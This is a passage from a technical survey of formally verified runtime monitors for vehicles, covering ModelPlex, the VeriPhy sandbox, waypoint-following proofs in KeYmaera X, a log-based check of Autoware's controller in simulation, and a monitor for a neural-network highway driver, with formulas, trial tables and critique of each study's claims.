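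The corresponding theorem for the model monitor shows only that *J* would hold if the fallback had acted from the last good sample, when the violation began. The monitor detects the violation one sample later, after the plant has moved, so the system needs the prediction monitor and its bound to guarantee that the fallback still works at that point.

More recent work builds the existence of a safe command into the proof. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, describe a control envelope as a set of pairs, each consisting of a state and a command. They prove in dL that a system stays safe forever if two conditions hold for every pair in the set:

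- the state stays within the safety limits at every moment until the next sample, and
- at the next sample, at least one command forms a pair in the set with the new state.

For the car, the set contains every pair with *p* > 0 and *p* + *Tv* > 0. The next position is then positive, so *v* = 0 is always available.

For systems with many variables, it is hard to find such a set by hand. Numerical tools can compute one quickly, but these tools are unverified, and rounding errors could make the result wrong. As with the numerical search for Lyapunov functions, Hellwig and colleagues therefore use KeYmaera X to check the set, using compact evidence that the numerical tool returns with it.

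### Monitors for cars, trains and robots

Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors for the water tank and for four earlier case studies: adaptive cruise control, a car that adapts to changing speed limits, the European Train Control System, and a ground robot that avoids obstacles. The table gives the length of each safety proof and the size of the controller monitor, measured by its number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. The older prototype used KeYmaera 3, the predecessor of KeYmaera X.

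| Case study | Steps in safety proof | Monitor size, KeYmaera X | Monitor size, older prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 38 | 12 | 20 |
| Cruise control | 969 | 78 | 84 |
| Speed limit | 410 | 163 | 2,452 |
| Train control | 193 | – | 153 |
| Robot | 3,350 | 108 | 121 |

A long proof can yield a small monitor. The robot's safety proof has 3,350 steps, but its monitor has 108 operators, which an onboard computer can evaluate in a negligible part of a control cycle.

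The older prototype split the proof into many branches and repeated similar conditions in each, which is why its monitor for the speed-limit study is so large. An unverified external program then simplified the result, so KeYmaera 3 had to check the simplified monitor again. In the cruise control, speed-limit and robot studies, that check took more than 40 times as long as generating the monitor. The KeYmaera X version transforms the formula in one place and produces the correctness proof at the same time, without any manual steps.

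KeYmaera X has a trusted core of fewer than 2,000 lines of code, according to Platzer's overview. However, it relies on an external program, Mathematica or Z3, to decide arithmetic formulas, so an error in that program could affect the result.

Mitsch and Platzer also prove that, for one class of models, the method can always generate a monitor and decide whether a given monitor is correct. These models have no loops inside the control cycle, their differential equations have solutions that the prover can express, and any disturbance has a constant bound. The robot's equations don't have such solutions, but its controller monitor was still possible because it checks only the controller's decision.

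The monitors that check the physics were much harder to produce. KeYmaera X generated a model monitor only for the water tank, because at the time it couldn't handle differential inequalities or arbitrary differential equations in this kind of proof. The older prototype produced model monitors for cruise control (1,111 operators) and the speed-limit study (19,850 operators), but a person had to carry out many of the proof steps. Prediction monitors give the strongest guarantee, but the only one produced was for the water tank, so this type has the least evidence of working for vehicles.

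None of these monitors ran on a vehicle or a recorded drive, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms they would cause on the road. They were also formulas about exact real numbers, and turning one into a program for a real robot takes further verified steps, which the next section describes.

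## A verified monitor for a robot that follows waypoints

In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) wrote a dL model of a vehicle that steers and accelerates, and proved two theorems about it. They then compiled a ModelPlex monitor to machine code and ran it while a simulated car drove three courses.

### Why waypoints instead of obstacles

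A waypoint is a point on a planned route that the vehicle should pass through. A separate program, the planner, chooses the waypoints, and the controller drives the vehicle from each one to the next.

The ModelPlex case studies include a proof that a robot avoids collisions. Such a proof needs assumptions about the obstacles, such as how many there are and how they move, and the monitor is useful only where those assumptions hold. Bohrer and colleagues instead proved that the robot stays close to its planned path and meets the plan's speed limits. Someone still has to check that the plan avoids collisions, but the proof and the monitor don't depend on the surroundings.

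The choice also made it possible to prove liveness, which matters because a robot that never moves is safe but useless. It is hard even to define progress for a robot among obstacles, but a robot following waypoints should be able to reach the next one.

### A waypoint that moves toward the robot

The model uses coordinates in which the robot always sits at the origin, with *x* pointing forward and *y* to the left. The waypoint at (*x*, *y*) moves toward the robot:

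*x*′ = *v*(*ky* − 1), *y*′ = −*vkx*, *v*′ = *a*.

Here *v* is the robot's speed and *a* its acceleration. The curvature *k* is 1 divided by the radius of the turn, positive for left turns and zero for straight driving. The controller runs again within *T* seconds, and the robot never reverses.

If *k* = 0.1, the robot turns left on a circle with a radius of 10 metres. In the robot's coordinates, the waypoint moves clockwise around a point 10 metres to the robot's left. A waypoint that starts 8 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left reaches the origin. The proof is simpler because the equations have no heading angle and therefore no sines or cosines. These coordinates also suit real robots, whose sensors measure positions relative to the robot.

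No vehicle follows a perfect arc, so the model widens each arc into a ring-shaped corridor that extends a distance ε on either side. For the same reason, the robot counts as having reached the waypoint when it is within ε of it. With ε = 1 metre, the robot in the example may drive on any circle with a radius between about 7.9 and 13.2 metres. The next section gives the exact formulas for the corridor and the speeds.

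Each waypoint also has a minimum and a maximum speed, which apply only on arrival. Until then, the robot may drive faster if it has room to slow down. Suppose the maximum is 6 m/s and the robot can brake at 4 m/s². Slowing from 10 m/s on a straight road takes 8 metres, so with the tolerance the robot must start braking at least 9 metres before the waypoint. In curves the model requires more room, because the inner edge of the corridor is shorter than the outer edge.

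The model's controller may pick any waypoint, speed range, curvature and acceleration that pass two tests. The first test, Feas, checks that the robot is inside the corridor and that the speed range is wide enough. The second, Go, checks that the acceleration leaves enough distance to reach the permitted speeds.

### The two theorems

The safety theorem assumes that the robot starts inside the corridor with enough distance to correct its speed. Under this assumption, a robot within ε of its waypoint has a permitted speed after any number of control cycles, provided that every choice passes the tests. The invariant used in the proof also implies that the robot never leaves the corridor.

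A robot that never gets near a waypoint also satisfies this theorem, so a second theorem is needed to establish liveness. It applies to any state that the robot can reach through permitted choices. If the robot is still moving and the waypoint is still ahead, some sequence of permitted accelerations brings it within ε of the waypoint at a permitted speed. In the sequence used in the proof, the robot accelerates fully if its speed is too low or brakes fully if it is too high, then holds its speed. The distance to the waypoint then shrinks until the robot arrives.

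The liveness theorem shows that the tests always permit accelerations that would bring a moving robot to its waypoint. It doesn't show that a particular controller will get the robot there, because the controller may choose other permitted accelerations. The theorem also doesn't cover a robot that has braked to a complete stop.

The safety proof took 279 user interactions and about 54,000 automatic steps in KeYmaera X, and the liveness proof took 589 interactions and about 226,000 automatic steps. The hardest part was finding the invariants. The natural formula for slowing down in time was not an invariant, so the team had to generalise it by hand. But ε, *T* and the acceleration limits are symbols in the proofs, so applying the proofs to another vehicle of the same kind requires only new values for these symbols.

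Ishii found that the proofs of both theorems relied on tactics missing from recent releases of KeYmaera X, and proved the theorems again for a slightly modified model. In *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bohrer and Platzer (2021) rewrote the safety proof in Kaisar, a language meant to make proofs easier to read and revise. The other six driving proofs in their comparison became shorter in Kaisar, but this one became longer than the original 294 lines.

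### From the proof to machine code

A monitor proved correct on paper can still fail through a rounding error or a compiler bug. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, had already built a toolchain that extends the proof to the executable program:

1. KeYmaera X checks the safety proof of the dL model.
2. ModelPlex generates the monitors, and VeriPhy places them in a control loop called a sandbox, together with a proof that the loop is safe. In each cycle, the sandbox requests a command from the untrusted controller, sends either that command or the fallback, and then checks how the vehicle moved.
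3. VeriPhy replaces real numbers with pairs of 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound.
4. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates the sandbox into machine code.

Because the third step uses bounds, each comparison can be true, false or unknown. If a distance is known only to lie between 5.4 and 5.6 cm, a test of whether it is at least 5.5 cm returns "unknown", which the sandbox treats as a failure. A proof in Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant, shows that any formula true for the bounds is also true for the real numbers inside them.

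The plant monitor checks the vehicle's motion. It serves the same purpose as the model monitor from the previous section but uses invariants from the proof instead of exact equalities. In VeriPhy's example, a small robot drives at speed *v* toward a wall at distance *d*. A model monitor would require *d*⁺ = *d* − *vt*⁺, whereas the plant monitor requires only *d*⁺ ≥ *v*(*T* − *t*⁺), so that the robot can't hit the wall before the controller must run again.

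Suppose the robot starts 50 cm from the wall at 25 cm/s, with *T* = 0.22 seconds, and the next measurement comes after 0.2 seconds. The model predicts 45 cm, but the plant monitor accepts any distance of at least 0.5 cm. This tolerance avoids false alarms from small errors, but the monitor can also miss a large departure from the model while the wall is still far away.

The team tested the sandbox on a waypoint-following GoPiGo3 robot, using a controller designed to jump to the robot's full speed of 25 cm/s near an obstacle. At that speed the robot covers 5.5 cm in the longest control cycle, so the monitor rejects the command when the obstacle is closer than that. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it.

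Users must still trust some software that the proofs don't cover, including the cores of two proof assistants (about 12,000 lines of code), a parser, the arithmetic solver, and the mechanism that keeps the untrusted controller out of the sandbox's memory. They must also trust the sensors to report true values and the actuators to carry out commands. The waypoint system also needs a safe plan, because the monitor accepts commands that follow the plan even if it leads through a wall.

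When the plant monitor fails, VeriPhy's sandbox exits its loop and returns control to the user's recovery code. The waypoint system brakes and later resumes normal driving. As with the model monitor, neither response comes with a full guarantee.

### Three courses in a car simulator

Bohrer and colleagues tested the waypoint monitor in AirSim, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics. They used a rectangular course with medium turns, a second course with tight turns at low speed, and a clover-shaped course with wide curves at high speed. The tolerance ε was 1 metre.

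A "bang-bang" controller always steered either hard left or hard right. Three PD (proportional-derivative) controllers, set for different speeds, steered according to how far the car's position and heading were from their targets. Amateur human drivers provided a baseline.

| Course | Driver | Average speed (m/s) | Controller monitor failures | Plant monitor failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Bang-bang | 4.3 | 0.5% | 36.8% |
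| | PD1 | 6.32 | 0.1% | 8.23% |
| | PD2 | 7.16 | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| | PD3 | 12.6 | 0.19% | 14% |
| | Human | 9.92 | 1.14% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | Bang-bang | 3.78 | 1.0% | 18.6% |
| | PD1 | 3.95 | 1.0% | 3.95% |
| | PD2 | 4.43 | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| | PD3 | 4.69 | 4.7% | 11% |
| | Human | 9.66 | 3.61% | 21.1% |
| Clover | Bang-bang | did not finish | – | – |
| | PD1 | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |
| | PD2 | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |
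| | PD3 | 29.5 | 0.19% | 66% |
| | Human | 28.9 | 0.29% | 48% |

The car completed every course, except that under bang-bang control it couldn't track the long curves of the clover. Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations. The controller monitor rarely failed, so the model permitted almost all of the commands. The plant monitor failed far more often because the simulated car didn't move as the model predicts.

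Bohrer and colleagues conclude that more aggressive controllers break the model's assumptions more often. The PD controllers show this most clearly. In the tight turns, PD3 was 19% faster than PD1, but its plant monitor failure rate was 11%, compared with 3.95% for PD1. The bang-bang controller was the slowest on both courses it finished, yet it failed the plant monitor more than four times as often as PD1, so speed isn't the only cause. The model allows the curvature to jump between control cycles, but a real car can't change direction that abruptly.

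The paper's claim that the formal guarantees apply most of the time holds for the first two courses. On the clover, the plant monitor failed in about two-thirds of the checks with every PD controller, so the proof covered little of those drives. How strongly the fallback intervened there is also unclear, since a car that braked hard at every failure could hardly have averaged 29.5 m/s.

A larger ε would reduce the failures, but even 1 metre is a lot on a public road. A car 1.8 metres wide that strays 1 metre from the centre of a 3.5-metre lane is partly outside it. The trials also used exact sensor readings, and the guarantees assume perfect sensing.

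### Tolerating small violations

In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) tried to make the monitor less disruptive. They observed that disturbances often make a vehicle briefly fail the waypoint monitor's check, and that braking each time would interrupt the drive for little benefit. The monitor also can't detect the edge of the road, because it only uses the waypoint's position relative to the car.

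They therefore added a second check, based on reachability analysis. In each control cycle, a program called Flow* computes a region containing every position that the car could reach within a short time, given bounds on the uncertainty in its state and commands. The check fails if this region touches an obstacle or the edge of the track. Together, the two checks determine who drives:

| Waypoint monitor | Reachability check | Zone | Response |
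|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | green | the normal controller drives |
| fail | pass | yellow | the normal controller drives while the system looks for a recovery state |
| pass or fail | fail | red | the fallback takes over |

In the yellow zone, the system predicts where commands close to the last safe one would lead. Among the predicted states that pass both checks, it stores the one closest to the waypoint. If the car is about to enter the red zone, the fallback steers toward the last stored state. The fallback is a model predictive controller, which repeatedly computes the best commands for the next few steps, so it can steer around a danger instead of only braking.

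The normal controller was a neural network trained to imitate a conventional path-tracking controller. It drove well on an L-shaped track in a racing-car simulator, but the waypoint monitor still raised alarms, for example when the car had just passed a waypoint and the next one hadn't arrived yet, or when the network corrected a large deviation gently. The reachability check raised no alarms. With the waypoint monitor alone, the fallback would have intervened often for small deviations.

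The network ran off the road on a G-shaped track and a rounded square because its training data hadn't included such curves. With the two checks and the new fallback, the car stayed on both tracks. In another test, it passed three moving obstacles and stayed more than 0.25 metres from each, the distance the team used to account for the car's size. The fallback intervened at the first obstacle. Lin and colleagues give no failure rates, so the number of interventions can't be compared with the AirSim results.

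The smoother driving comes with weaker guarantees. In the yellow zone, the car has only the reachability check's short-term guarantee. The search for a recovery state relies on sampling and can miss one, and the fallback only gets as close to the stored state as it can. Lin and colleagues also used only the controller monitor, assuming that ε covers any difference between the model and the car. In the AirSim trials, the plant monitor, which tests that assumption, failed most often.

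Ishii points out that both studies used simple simulators rather than a practical driving system. Ishii applied a version of the same model to Autoware.

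## Checking Autoware driving logs against a verified model

The earlier tests of the waypoint model mostly used controllers that the researchers had built or trained for the purpose. Autoware's controller is production software written without this proof in mind. According to JAIST (2025), the Japanese research institute where Ishii works, public transport services already use Autoware. Ishii worked out the conditions under which the proved model covers this controller, then searched logs of simulated drives for violations of them.

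### How Autoware steers and controls its speed

Autoware's planning software sends the controller a trajectory, a list of waypoints each with a position, heading and speed. One part of the controller computes a steering angle δ from this list, and another computes an acceleration *a*.

In the setup Ishii tested, the steering part uses pure pursuit, which finds the point where the trajectory crosses a circle around the car and steers along the arc to that point. The circle's radius, called the lookahead distance, depends on the car's speed, among other things. Autoware's *Pure Pursuit Controller* gives a default range of 4.35 to 15 metres for this distance.

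Let the target be *x* metres ahead of the car and *y* metres to its left. The arc has to start in the direction the car is facing, so its centre is directly to the side, at (0, 1/*k*), where *k* is the curvature. The target lies on this circle if *x*² + (*y* − 1/*k*)² = 1/*k*², which gives

*k* = 2*y*/(*x*² + *y*²).

For a target 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, *k* is 2/101, or about 0.020 per metre, which corresponds to a turn radius of 50.5 metres. The steering angle is arctan(*Lk*), where *L* is the distance between the axles. For Autoware's sample vehicle, *L* is 2.79 metres, so the steering angle is 3.2 degrees.

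Pure pursuit is an optional steering controller in Autoware. Autoware's *Control component design* lists model predictive control as the default, and Ishii leaves that controller to future work.

The speed part is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. It multiplies the current speed error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change by separate factors, then adds the results. Ishii set these factors to 1, 0.1 and 0, and limited the sum to 1 m/s² in either direction. A car that is 0.5 m/s too slow therefore accelerates at 0.5 m/s², plus a little for past errors. The real program also filters the error. *Velocity Controller*, older documentation from TIER IV, the company that originally developed Autoware, describes corrections for road slope and delay.

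### Two models and a proposition

Ishii wrote two models in dL. The first, TF (for "trajectory follower"), has the same structure as the software. It picks a waypoint, computes δ and *a*, and lets the car move for up to *T* seconds under the differential equations given in the first section. It includes the speed controller only as a function with no definition.

TF contains trigonometric functions, which KeYmaera X handles badly. The theorems are therefore about a second model, GR (for "ground robot"), a slightly modified version of the model by Bohrer and colleagues. GR permits any command that passes the tests Feas and Go, so it covers any controller, including a PID controller, as long as the controller's commands pass.

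Like the original, GR describes the target relative to the car. Suppose the car is at (100, 50) on the map, facing along the *Y* axis, and the waypoint is at (99, 60). In the car's coordinates the waypoint is at (10, 1), 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left. For a car at (*X*, *Y*) with heading ψ and a waypoint at (*X*_w, *Y*_w), the conversion is

*x* = cos ψ (*X*_w − *X*) + sin ψ (*Y*_w − *Y*)
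*y* = −sin ψ (*X*_w − *X*) + cos ψ (*Y*_w − *Y*).

Differentiating these two lines shows that both models describe the same motion. The heading changes at rate *vk*, because *k* = tan(δ)/*L*. This rotation contributes *vky* to *x*′ and −*vkx* to *y*′. The car's forward motion contributes −*v* to *x*′ and nothing to *y*′. Adding these contributions gives *x*′ = *v*(*ky* − 1) and *y*′ = −*vkx*, which are GR's equations.

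Proposition 1 states that GR simulates TF, meaning that GR can reach every state that TF can reach, once that state is in the car's coordinates. It has two conditions:

- the first state satisfies a formula called Init, and
- every later choice of *k* and *a* passes Feas and Go.

The proof goes through a run step by step. GR's controller could also have chosen any command that passes the tests, and the two sets of equations agree between commands. GR's safety theorem therefore applies to any drive whose log meets both conditions, provided that the car behaves like TF.

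TF only approximates the car, because it assumes that a steering command takes effect at once. The simulator settings for Autoware's sample vehicle delay the command by 0.24 seconds, and the wheels then approach the new angle with a time constant of 0.27 seconds. At 10 m/s the car travels 2.4 metres before the wheels start to turn. Ishii doesn't report whether the trial used these values.

Like Lin and colleagues, Ishii has no plant monitor to detect such differences. But the script keeps one target for a whole stretch of driving, so a car that drifts far enough off course will still fail the corridor test below.

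### The formulas

The user chooses two tolerances, ε for position and ε_v for speed. The permitted speeds on arrival run from *v*_l = *v*_w − ε_v to *v*_h = *v*_w + ε_v, where *v*_w is the waypoint's planned speed. The constants *A* and *B* are the maximum acceleration and braking.

| Name | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ann | \|*k*\|ε ≤ 1 and \|*k*(*x*² + *y*² − ε²)/2 − *y*\| < ε |
| Speed | 0 ≤ *v*_l < *v*_h, and neither *AT* nor *BT* exceeds *v*_h − *v*_l |
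| Feas | Ann and Speed |
| Go | −*B* ≤ *a* ≤ *A*, *v* + *aT* ≥ 0, and enough distance to reach the permitted speeds |
| Init | *T*, ε, *A* and *B* are positive, *v* ≥ 0, Feas holds, and there is enough distance to reach the permitted speeds |

Ann, short for "annulus", is the corridor test. Its second inequality holds exactly when the waypoint's distance from the centre of the turn differs from the turning radius by less than ε, so a car that keeps its current curvature will pass within ε of the waypoint.

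If the waypoint is again at (10, 1) but the curvature is 0.03 per metre instead of 0.020, the left-hand side with ε = 0.2 is |0.03 × 100.96/2 − 1|, or 0.51 metres, and the test fails. With ε = 0.8, the left-hand side is still 0.51 metres, but that is now small enough for the test to succeed. The car would pass about half a metre to the left of the waypoint.

Pure pursuit would never compute 0.03 for that waypoint, but it might for a later one. As the car advances, the lookahead circle reaches waypoints further along the road. If the road bends more sharply there, the controller starts to turn before the car has reached the original target. The test checks whether steering toward these later targets takes the car too far from the first one.

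The distance condition in Go has one half for cars that are too fast and one for cars that are too slow. The half for fast cars is

(*v* ≤ *v*_h and *v* + *aT* ≤ *v*_h) or (1 + |*k*|ε)² (*vT* + *aT*²/2 + ((*v* + *aT*)² − *v*_h²)/(2*B*)) + ε ≤ *x*.

Either the car is within the limit and will still be after the next step, or the waypoint is far enough ahead. The required distance consists of the distance the car covers during the step, the distance it then needs to brake to *v*_h, and the tolerance. The first factor adds the extra distance the model requires in curves.

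Suppose a car on a straight road is doing 10 m/s and braking at 1.5 m/s², which is also the value of *B*. The waypoint's planned speed is 5 m/s and ε_v is 0.8, so *v*_h is 5.8. With *T* = 0.03 seconds and ε = 0.2 metres, the car covers 0.3 metres during the step, needs another 21.8 metres to slow to *v*_h, and must keep 0.2 metres in reserve, for a total of 22.3 metres. A waypoint 10 metres ahead therefore fails the test, while one 25 metres ahead passes.

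Each command lasts 0.03 seconds, so it changes this distance only slightly. If the car held its speed of 10 m/s for one more step, it would need 22.6 metres. At 22.5 metres from the waypoint, a command to brake therefore passes the check, while a command to hold 10 m/s fails it.

### From two log files to a verdict

Autoware's steering module calculates the point it aims for but doesn't publish the waypoint's speed. Ishii changed the module so that it also publishes the first waypoint beyond the lookahead distance, together with the car's position, heading and speed. One log file holds the waypoints and car states. The other holds the commands, which come from a message that Autoware already sends.

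A Python script then processes the files:

1. It matches the rows of the two files by their timestamps.
2. It starts a window at every 50th step, or about every 1.5 seconds. Each window takes the current waypoint as its target and continues until the car gets there. Windows may overlap.
3. It converts the positions in each window to the car's coordinates.
4. It tests Init on the first row, and Feas and Go on every row.
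5. It tests separately whether the car came within ε of the target at a permitted speed.

For the last test, the script draws a straight line between the car's positions in consecutive rows and checks whether the line touches the target area. Checking single rows isn't enough. At 10 m/s the car moves 0.3 metres between rows, so with ε = 0.1 it could cross the whole area without any row recording a position inside it. If the target is behind the car and no line has touched the area, the car missed.

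Here are three rows from an invented window with the target at (10, 1), a planned speed of 5 m/s, ε = 0.2 and ε_v = 0.8. The other values are the same as in the braking example.

| Time (s) | Target ahead, left (m) | *v* (m/s) | *a* (m/s²) | *k* (1/m) | Corridor error (m) | Ann | Distance needed (m) | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 10.00, 1.00 | 6.50 | −1.0 | 0.020 | 0.01 | pass | 3.2 | pass |
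| 0.66 | 5.98, 0.35 | 5.84 | −1.0 | 0.050 | 0.55 | **fail** | 0.4 | pass |
| 1.71 | 0.09, −0.04 | 5.60 | 0.0 | 0.020 | 0.04 | pass | none | pass |

At 0.66 seconds the controller steered for a sharper bend. If it had kept that curvature, the car would have missed the target by more than half a metre. It corrected the curvature in the next row, 0.03 seconds later, and the car arrived 4 centimetres off target. One bad row fails a window, so the script counts this window as a violation in which the car still reached its target.

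Ishii describes the method as a manual implementation of ModelPlex. The formulas come from the proof, but a person wrote the program that evaluates them, and that program has no correctness proof.

### The trial

Ishii picked 100 short lane sections at random from a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, and listed the destinations within a set range of each. This gave 163 driving tasks, in which the car started from rest and had to stop at its destination. Autoware drove each task in two simulators. The simpler one, described in TIER IV's *Simple Planning Simulator*, moves the car in two dimensions with a basic vehicle model. The other, AWSIM, uses a game engine to simulate the physics in more detail.

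The script checked the logs at 42 settings, combining seven values of ε from 0.025 to 1.6 m with six values of ε_v from 0.1 to 3.2 m/s. Depending on the setting, there were 2,651 to 2,817 windows for the simple simulator and 1,972 to 2,054 for AWSIM. The table shows how the windows divided at five of the settings. "Passed" means that Feas and Go held in every row.

| Simulator | ε (m) | ε_v (m/s) | Failed Init | Passed, reached | Violation, reached | Violation, missed |
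|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.2 | 0.8 | 9.4% | 83.9% | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| | 0.05 | 0.8 | 9.5% | 63.9% | 6.6% | 20.1% |
| | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9.5% | 84.9% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.5% | 70.4% | 3.0% | 17.2% |
| | 0.2 | 3.2 | 9.4% | 84.6% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| AWSIM | 0.2 | 0.8 | 11.2% | 77.3% | 1.2% | 10.3% |
| | 0.05 | 0.8 | 12.7% | 43.7% | 3.8% | 39.8% |
| | 0.8 | 0.8 | 11.4% | 80.7% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
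| | 0.2 | 0.2 | 11.2% | 66.5% | 2.8% | 19.5% |
| | 0.2 | 3.2 | 11.1% | 77.7% | 6.4% | 4.8% |

No window that passed the checks missed its target in either simulator at any setting, so the table has no column for that case. AWSIM's more detailed physics made the car less accurate. At 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, 10.3% of AWSIM windows violated a condition and missed their target, compared with 5.7% in the simple simulator.

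The AWSIM figures have been corrected. In the conference version of the paper, Ishii counted 41 AWSIM tasks as failed, but a fault in how the experiments ran as a batch probably caused these failures. After a rerun of those tasks, 19 of the 163 still produced no log, compared with 7 in the simple simulator. The conclusions didn't change.

### Choosing the tolerances

Ishii compares the settings by what share of the windows that reached their target had also passed every check. At 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, this share is 98.7% in the simple simulator and 98.5% in AWSIM. Ishii concludes that Autoware reaches its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 m/s.

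That conclusion puts no limit on Autoware's errors, because the share ignores windows that miss and can be high even when the car often fails to arrive. In AWSIM with ε = 0.05 it is 92%, although 39.8% of the windows violated a condition and missed. At the recommended tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, about 94% of the windows that satisfied Init reached their target in the simple simulator, and 88% did in AWSIM. The same drives were used to set and evaluate the tolerances, so new routes might favour slightly different values.

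If ε is too small, the corridor is narrower than the car's normal errors, and Ann fails often. Raising ε widens the corridor but makes Go stricter. For example, a car braking at 1.5 m/s² from 7 m/s to 5.8 m/s in a bend with a curvature of 0.1 needs 5.5 metres at ε = 0.2 and 8.5 metres at ε = 1.6. If the waypoint is 8 metres ahead, the car passes Go at the smaller tolerance and fails it at the larger one. In the trial, once both tolerances were at least 1.6, no window missed its target, but violations of Go were common.

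Loosening the speed tolerance from 0.8 to 3.2 m/s reduces the share of windows with a violation in the simple simulator only from 6.8% to 6.0%. However, most of these windows then count as having reached the target, so they become the false alarms described in the first section. The logs also contain occasional accelerations of up to 2.5 m/s² in either direction, and one such row fails Go whatever the tolerances ε and ε_v are.

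Ishii set *A* and *B* to 1.5 m/s² to let most of these outliers through, even though the controller's own limit was 1 m/s². These constants also determine the braking assumed in Go. In the example of the car slowing from 10 m/s to 5.8, the required distance is 22.3 metres with *B* = 1.5, but a car that never brakes harder than 1 m/s² needs 33.4 metres. Starting 25 metres away, such a car would pass at first and fail with about 17 metres left. The monitor would detect the problem before the waypoint, but too late for this controller to correct it. The delay is harmless in an offline check, but an online monitor would need a value of *B* that matches the car's actual braking.

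### Why no window passed and missed

Ishii calls the monitor sound because the car reached its target in every window that passed. The liveness theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it shows only that some permitted accelerations would bring the car there with the curvature held fixed. Autoware sets its own accelerations and changes the curvature at each new waypoint. The claim therefore rests on observations from roughly 2,300 passing windows in the simple simulator and 1,550 in AWSIM at the recommended setting. These windows come from about 150 drives in each simulator and partly overlap, so there are fewer independent tests than windows.

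The formulas also make this observation very likely. When the car draws level with the target, *x* is zero, and Ann then holds only if |*y*| is below ε (or if the target is on the far side of the turning circle, which is irrelevant over such short distances). Similarly, once the target is less than ε ahead, Go holds only if the speed is already in the permitted range, because there is no distance left for correcting it. A car that passes in every row and gets as far as its target has therefore almost met the definition of reaching it, and could miss only in the gaps between rows.

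A car that never reaches the target could still pass the checks. For example, a car standing still on a straight road, 8 metres before a waypoint with a minimum speed of 4.2 m/s, passes every check for as long as it stands there, because 6.1 metres would be enough to reach that speed. Ishii excluded windows that didn't cover the whole way to the target, so a stalled car would not have appeared in the table. The absence of windows with both a pass and a miss is therefore good evidence that the script and the formulas agree on real controller output, but weaker evidence that a passing car will arrive.

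An online version of the monitor would also fail to detect that a car has stopped making progress. While the checks pass, the car is in its corridor and could still reach its goal at a permitted speed. An alarm for lack of progress would need a separate condition, such as a deadline.

### What the figures leave out

Around a tenth of the windows failed Init and received no verdict. For the simple simulator, the share is 9.4% or 9.5% at all five tolerance settings, so the tolerances can't be the main reason, and the study gives no other reason. Proposition 1 doesn't apply to these windows, and the table doesn't show how many of them reached their targets.

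The results also exclude the tasks without logs. The error messages refer to sensor data and planned trajectories, but Ishii couldn't determine the cause of the failures. They were more common when the curvature exceeded 0.2 per metre, a turn radius of less than 5 metres. If the tightest turns were excluded most often, the remaining windows are easier than the full set of tasks, and AWSIM's figures are probably somewhat too good. Ishii's argument that the exclusions don't affect the comparison between passing and reaching is reasonable, but they do affect the accuracy estimate.

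All the drives were simple simulated trips from start to destination. Following waypoints accurately also doesn't prevent collisions. In earlier tests of whole driving scenarios, JAIST found that Autoware sometimes failed to avoid a crash when another car cut in at high speed or changed lanes abruptly. Those tests didn't examine the controller's internals, and Ishii's monitor doesn't track other cars, so neither method could have produced the other's findings.

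The study used Autoware Universe 0.50.0, but the Autoware Foundation announced Autoware 2.0 on 2 November 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自動運転ソフト「Autoware 2.0」公開 AI方式に対応、ティアフォーが開発主導* (2026). Users can now choose an AI planner to propose the car's path, although rule-based planning remains the default. The proofs wouldn't need to change, because GR accepts waypoints from any source. The measured accuracy might change if an AI planner's waypoints or speeds are different enough to be harder for the controller to follow.

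## A monitor for a neural network that drives on a highway

Unlike Autoware's controller, which computes its commands from readable formulas, a neural network uses thousands of learned weights, from which an engineer can learn little about when it will brake. ModelPlex can still produce a monitor for the network, because a controller monitor needs only the measured state and the command that follows. Prebet and colleagues did this for a network that drives in highway-env, a simple traffic simulator. The task was the 2025 case study of ABZ, a conference on formal methods.

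### Two cars in one lane

The model contains the controlled car and one other car, both of length *L*, in a single lane. Neither car reverses or exceeds a top speed *V*. The other car may change its acceleration at any moment, while the controller runs at irregular intervals of up to *T* seconds.

The strength of the brakes also varies. The controlled car can always brake at *b* metres per second squared, but may brake harder, up to a limit *B* that applies to both cars. (The paper writes these constants as negative accelerations.)

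For a controlled car driving behind another car, the theorem assumes that the two start at least *L* apart, measured from the same point on each car. It also assumes that they would still be more than *L* apart if both braked to a stop, with the front car decelerating at *B* and the controlled car at the lower rate *b*. Under these assumptions, the cars never collide if every later command either passes a check called safeBack or is replaced by braking. The proof has about 21,000 steps, and KeYmaera X checks it in 15 seconds.

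A matching theorem covers a controlled car that drives ahead of the other car. The other car might accelerate into it, so the fallback is to accelerate away. With only two cars the fallbacks never conflict, but a real car often has one neighbour in front and another behind. It can't brake for one and accelerate away from the other at the same time, and neither theorem covers this case. The rest of the work concerns a controlled car that drives behind.

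### The condition safeBack

Let *d* be the distance between the cars, *v* and *v*_f the speeds of the controlled car and the front car, and *a* the acceleration that the controller has chosen. In the worst case the front car brakes at *B* and stops after *v*_f²/(2*B*) metres. The command passes if *d* ≥ *L* and

*S* + *L* < *d* + *v*_f²/(2*B*),

where *S* is the distance that the controlled car needs to stop. The formula for *S* depends on the command:

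- If the car brakes at *b* or harder, *S* = *v*²/(2*b*). The formula uses *b* even when the car is braking harder, because the stronger braking may not last.
- If the car brakes more gently but will stop within *T* seconds anyway, *S* = *v*²/(2|*a*|).
- For any other command, *S* = *v*²/(2*b*) + (1 + *a*/*b*)(*vT* + *aT*²/2).

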